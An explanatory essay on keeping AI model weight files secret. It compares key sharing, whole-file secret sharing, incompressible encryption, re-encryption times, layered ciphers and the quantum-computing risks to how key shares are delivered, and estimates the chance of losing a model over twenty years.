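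Guan, Wichs and Zhandry developed a stronger version, incompressible encryption, in *Incompressible Cryptography* (2022). An attacker who later gets the key learns nothing unless they kept almost the entire ciphertext. The basic construction again produces a ciphertext much longer than the message. Another adds almost no overhead, so a 2 TB file would need little more than 2 TB, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of hiding how a program works that is far too slow for practical use. Branco, Döttling and Dujmović achieved the same low overhead later that year from more standard assumptions. Their method still relies on public-key arithmetic, which is much slower than AES, so it is probably impractical for terabytes today.

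In a 2023 paper on mass surveillance, Guan, Wichs and Zhandry also considered an attacker who collects many ciphertexts. They aim to ensure that an attacker who can store only 1% of the encrypted data can read only about 1% of the messages, even if the keys leak. For thirty daily checkpoints totalling 60 TB, a thief with room for 6 TB could then read about three checkpoints. With ordinary encryption, the thief could instead keep and read a tenth of each checkpoint.

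### When can the owner rely on something being missing?

These methods are most useful when the owner can limit how much data leaves a site. Under RAND's suggested limit, a thief could send out 100 GB of the ciphertext a year. With ordinary encryption, a thief with a leaked key could decrypt each part as soon as it arrived, but with incompressible encryption, the thief would have to continue for almost twenty years before the key was of any use. If the owner lengthened the ciphertext to 20 TB, the theft would take almost two hundred years under the same limit.

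Protection against partial theft is most useful when the thief has nearly all of the model. A third of the layers will not run as a complete model, but someone missing only a few per cent of the weights might be able to repair the model with further training.

None of these methods helps if the key leaks and a thief has copied the complete ciphertext, including any parts stored separately, because the thief then has everything the rightful owner uses to decrypt the file. Kapusta and colleagues state that they guarantee nothing in this case.

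The owner can ensure that such a thief lacks part of the ciphertext by always storing that part separately. Kapusta and colleagues mention keeping one small fragment on the user's own device and the rest in the cloud. With Bastion, withholding two blocks, or 32 bytes, would be enough.

However, the owner then has to protect those 32 bytes from theft and loss, just like a key. The withheld piece is in effect an extra key share that every recovery requires. Ordinary encryption can achieve the same thing more simply. The owner draws two random 32-byte numbers, uses their XOR as the encryption key and stores them in separate places. Losing either number would make the file unrecoverable, so the owner can share each one among a different group of five holders.

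## Does sharing the whole file protect against a future break of the cipher?

A thief who has copied the ciphertext but cannot reach any holder can wait for somebody to break the cipher. If that happens, key sharing fails even if no key share is stolen, and so does Krawczyk's scheme if the thief has three fragments. Whole-file sharing does not need a cipher, so one or two stolen shares stay useless however much mathematics and computers improve. This is its main advantage over key sharing, but the dealer can easily lose it when making or sending the shares.

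### An archive without encryption

*POTSHARDS* (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007) describes an archive built around this advantage. It gives the example of DES, which people considered secure in 1976 but could crack in under a day by 1999. Anyone who had copied a DES-encrypted archive in 1976 could have decrypted it 23 years later.

POTSHARDS cuts files into blocks and splits each block twice. It first uses XOR to split the block into two strings, both needed to recover it. It then uses Shamir's scheme to split each string into three pieces, any two of which recover the string. The six pieces go to independently run archives, so a 2 TB file takes up 12 TB, compared with 10 TB for three-of-five sharing. A thief needs four pieces, two for each string. But losing two pieces of the same string makes the block unrecoverable, so the archives also store redundant data to rebuild lost pieces.

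The design also has to work when the original owner is dead and the list of pieces is lost. Each piece therefore contains an approximate pointer, a range of names that includes the name of the next piece. An heir who convinces every archive of their right to the data can collect all the pieces and test which ones fit together. A thief with one piece would have to request every name in the range, including many that belong to no piece, and the archives could notice. This helps an archive that stores files for many users, but it would hardly protect a weight file whose holders store nothing else, because the thief would take everything they hold.

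In the journal version of *POTSHARDS* (2009), Storer, Greenan and colleagues tested a rewritten program and also timed Shamir's scheme alone. The table shows what their speeds would mean for a 2 TB file:

| Test | Splitting or writing | Time for 2 TB | Recovering or reading | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system, 2007 | 2.86 MB/s | 8.1 days | 4.66 MB/s | 5 days |
| One client, 2009 | 4.17 MB/s | 5.6 days | 6.12 MB/s | 3.8 days |
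| Shamir's scheme alone, three of five, 2009 | 7.6 MB/s | 3 days | 19.3 MB/s | 29 hours |

These are prototype speeds on old hardware, and several machines could share the work. An owner archiving one finished model could have tolerated even these speeds. A more serious problem was that the 2007 system could not refresh shares. Storer and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to stop an intruder who collected shares over many years.

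### Re-encryption takes months for an archive and under an hour for a model

If a cipher starts to look weak, the owner can re-encrypt everything with a better one. Smith and colleagues doubt that large archives could do this in time. They divided the size of several archives by the speed at which each can read its data:

| Archive | Size | Data read per day | Time to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
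| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 80 PB | 400 TB | 6.75 months |
| ECMWF, the European weather centre | 37.9 PB | 120 TB | 10.35 months |
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory | 230 PB | 909 TB | 8.3 months |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB. Writing the data back would at least double these times, and the archive's normal work could double them again, so Oak Ridge might need more than two years. Data not yet re-encrypted would be vulnerable during that time.

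A single model is much smaller. Reading and rewriting 2 TB over a 10-gigabit connection takes about 54 minutes, and a developer with 1,000 such files could re-encrypt them all in 37 days. The argument about slow re-encryption is therefore weak for model weights, but the argument about stolen copies still applies.

### Quantum computers are not known to threaten AES-256

Quantum computers can solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. One quantum method, Grover's algorithm, can find the key of a cipher such as AES in a number of steps that is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. A 256-bit key would then take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find instead of 2²⁵⁶.

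A quantum computer that performed a billion of these steps per second would still need about 10²² years to search the keys. Dividing the keys among several machines speeds up the search only by the square root of the number of machines, so a trillion of them would need about 10¹⁶ years. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, calls it a misconception that quantum computers halve the security of such keys, and considers even 128-bit AES safe.

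Official guidance is consistent with this. The US National Security Agency's guidance for national security systems specifies AES with 256-bit keys for every classification level, as part of a list of algorithms meant to resist quantum computers (NSA, 2024). Stern (2026) presented the same list in March 2026 and expected no major revisions to it during the transition.

The remaining danger is an unexpected mathematical discovery. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. Smith and colleagues note that people assume it is because two decades of attempts have produced no practical attack. A proof would have to settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

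AI may make such discoveries more likely. According to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November that an algorithm it had developed lowered its long-term confidence in two major encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Two days later, the NSA called discoveries by AI companies a significant threat to cryptographic systems. The White House cyber office and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, saw no immediate or widespread threat. The two standards are for public-key encryption, which relies on different mathematics from AES, so the announcement is not evidence of a weakness in AES. But it shows that confidence in a standard can fall within a few years of publication.

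### The key is easier to attack on its way to the holders

Public-key encryption lets people who have never shared a secret communicate privately. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them with Peter Shor's algorithm. He is not the Shor whose storage measurements appeared earlier.

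The owner of a weight file may use these public-key methods without realizing it. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, has traditionally used them to agree on a temporary AES key for each connection. If the dealer sends the key shares over such connections, an attacker can record the traffic and keep it with the stolen ciphertext. Once a suitable quantum computer exists, the attacker can recover three key shares from the recordings and decrypt the model without breaking AES or getting into any holder's systems. Encrypting the file's key under an RSA key carries the same risk, but encrypting it under another AES key does not.

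Estimates of when this will be possible range from 2030 to more than 30 years away, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, updated in November 2026. The Korea Times reports that some experts see a significant chance between 2029 and 2031. US federal agencies are working towards a deadline at the end of 2030 for their most sensitive systems, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, and Google is aiming for 2029.

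The replacement on the NSA's list is ML-KEM-1024. It also lets two parties agree on a temporary key, but it relies on a different mathematical problem, for which nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm. The owner can use it on ordinary computers without re-encrypting the weight file. Cloudflare told The Korea Times that 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption.

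The replacement protects only new connections. If an attacker recorded the delivery of the key shares before the upgrade, resending the same shares over a better connection would not help. Re-encrypting the model under a new key would protect it only if nobody had stolen the old ciphertext.

The newer methods could also turn out to be weak, so a dealer can combine an old and a new method to make the temporary key depend on both. With key sharing, the dealer can avoid public-key encryption by handing each holder a card with their 32-byte share on it. This is harder with whole-file sharing because each delivery is 2 TB.

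A future break of digital signatures would do less damage than a break of the cipher. A signature on a share only has to be unforgeable while somebody relies on it, so the dealer can add a stronger one before the old method fails. Smith and colleagues describe archives that keep adding new signed timestamps to old ones for this reason. Stronger encryption added after a theft would not protect the stolen copy.

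### Perfect secrecy needs truly random numbers

Whole-file sharing loses its perfect secrecy if the dealer relies on a cipher anywhere in the process, which Krawczyk said most installations did.

If the dealer uses AES to stretch a 32-byte seed into the coefficients, and a later break of AES reveals the seed, one share is enough to read the whole model. The owner would be storing 10 TB and still relying on AES, just as they would if they had shared only the key.

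Storer and colleagues suggested taking random numbers from a physical process, such as radioactive decay or thermal noise. Each refresh requires another 4 TB of random data from every holder. By the earlier estimate, Linux's source of true random data would need 40 days to produce that much, which would limit the holders to about nine refreshes a year.

An owner who cannot wait could XOR the outputs of two generators built on unrelated ciphers, each with its own seed. Secrecy would again be only computational, but an attacker would have to break both generators.

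### Perfect secrecy also needs a private channel

Smith and colleagues classify POTSHARDS as information-theoretically secure for stored data but only computationally secure for data in transit. An attacker who records the delivery of three shares over TLS can recover the file by breaking the connections' encryption. A quantum computer could break it if the connections used RSA or elliptic curves. Whole-file sharing can therefore fail before key sharing if the file shares travel over such connections and the key shares are delivered by hand.

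Recorded refresh messages are dangerous too. In the earlier refresh example, holder 3 dealt the parabola 3x + x² and sent 4 to holder 1 and 10 to holder 2. Someone who decrypts these two messages can solve for both coefficients and calculate the 5 that holder 3 kept. Two messages from each of the five holders reveal the entire refresh. An attacker can then convert new shares into old ones and combine shares stolen in different periods, so refreshing no longer protects against a mobile attacker.

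LINCOS, a storage system published in 2017, was designed to close this gap. It combines secret sharing with quantum key distribution, in which two sites exchange quantum states to produce random bits that an eavesdropper cannot learn. The sites use these bits as a one-time pad.

A 2 TB share needs 2 TB of fresh pad. At an illustrative rate of a million secret bits per second, a link would need 185 days to produce the pad for one share. During a refresh, each pair of holders exchanges 4 TB, which would take 370 days at the same rate, so even a yearly refresh would fall behind. Smith and colleagues call the approach promising but note that it needs special infrastructure and is not yet mature or cost-effective. They list PROPYLA (2018), SAFE (2020) and ELSA (2020) as successors. They also suggest revisiting the bounded storage model, where two sites agree on a pad by streaming more random data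 than an eavesdropper can store. The latest practical evaluation they found of that model dates from 2005.

For one finished model, the dealer can get the same secrecy by sending five disks with trusted couriers. Refreshing the shares this way would take 20 deliveries of 2 TB each.

Published check values can also weaken perfect secrecy. An attacker with unlimited computing power could use an ordinary hash of the weight file to rule out almost every possible file. POTSHARDS avoids this by splitting the hash along with the data. LINCOS uses Pedersen commitments, which reveal nothing even to such an attacker. A quantum computer could calculate the coefficients from the values that holders publish under Feldman's scheme, so an owner who wants lasting secrecy needs Pedersen's method there as well.

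Which protection is left depends on how the dealer made and delivered the shares:

| Arrangement | What the attacker has copied | If a quantum computer breaks RSA and elliptic curves | If somebody breaks AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key sharing, key shares sent over old TLS | The ciphertext and the traffic to three holders | The whole file | The whole file |
| Key sharing, key shares delivered by hand | The ciphertext | Nothing | The whole file |
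| Whole-file sharing, shares sent over old TLS | The traffic to three holders | The whole file | The whole file |
| Whole-file sharing with an AES-based generator, disks delivered by hand | One share | Nothing | Possibly the whole file |
| Whole-file sharing with true random data, disks delivered by hand | Two shares | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the last arrangement has the advantage that POTSHARDS was meant to provide. Smith and colleagues warn that even then an attacker might learn a few bits about each share without copying it, for example from a device's power use. Shamir's scheme is vulnerable to such leaks. With byte-sized shares, an attacker who learns one suitable bit of information about each byte of three shares can work out one bit of each byte of the file.

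### Two ciphers cost less than five full shares

An owner worried about AES can encrypt the file again with a different cipher and an independent key. ArchiveSafeLT, another system that Smith and colleagues discuss, protects archives with layers of encryption like this.

In the small example of Krawczyk's scheme, the file started with 5, 4, 2, and the toy cipher added 7, 10, 5 modulo 13, which gave 12, 1, 7. A second layer that adds 2, 4, 8, also modulo 13, turns this into 1, 5, 2. Somebody who breaks the first cipher and subtracts its numbers gets 7, 8, 10, which the second layer still protects. Real ciphers of this kind also add a stream of numbers, so the thief has to remove both streams to read the file.

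The second layer leaves the ciphertext at 2 TB and adds a second 32-byte share for each holder, or 160 bytes in all. It takes another ten minutes if the second cipher is as fast as AES was in Shor's test. The two keys must be independent, because otherwise an attacker who breaks one cipher and recovers its key can also remove the other layer. Smith and colleagues caution that other design mistakes can also make the combination insecure.

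The owner has to add the second layer before the theft. Two ciphers also do not provide perfect secrecy. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing. The real risk is higher because a general advance in codebreaking could defeat both at once. But the second layer protects against a flaw specific to one cipher, and it takes a tiny fraction of the resources that whole-file sharing does. DES and the hash function MD5 both failed because of flaws specific to their designs.

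### How long do the weights have to stay secret?

A break of the cipher matters only if it comes while the weights are still valuable. Medical records and state secrets may need protection for a lifetime or longer, which is the period Smith and colleagues had in mind. A model's commercial value is likely to fall much sooner, as its developer and competitors release better models. If anyone can download an equally good model three years after the theft, a thief who has to wait ten years for a break gains little commercially.

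A model's dangerous capabilities may outlast its commercial value. A model that can help its user break into computer networks or make a weapon can still do so after better models replace it, unless people have repaired the networks or found other defences. Running it will probably also become cheaper as hardware improves. The developer may therefore want to keep a model secret for decades after it stops earning money, particularly if the developer judged it too dangerous to release.

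Secrecy matters less, though, once other models with the same capability are freely available, because anyone who wants it could download one of those instead of breaking a cipher. Very long protection is most justified for a model whose dangerous abilities remain rare, or whose weights contain private information from its training data. The owner cannot know in advance which models these will be.

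Over such long periods, theft from the holders becomes a problem as well. Suppose the ciphertext has leaked, and the owner thinks AES-256 has a 1% chance of being broken within 20 years. This number is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the chance. With the earlier assumption that each holder has a 5% chance per year of being compromised, the chance of losing the model within 20 years would be:

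| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model within 20 years | Refresh traffic over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-file sharing, never refreshed | 75% | None |
| Key sharing, refreshed every year | 3.3% | About 13 KB |
| Whole-file sharing, refreshed every year | 2.3% | About 800 TB |

The last row also holds only if every refresh uses truly random data and perfectly private channels. An owner who can't provide these for 20 years would do better to share the key and refresh it, even if the cipher might fail.
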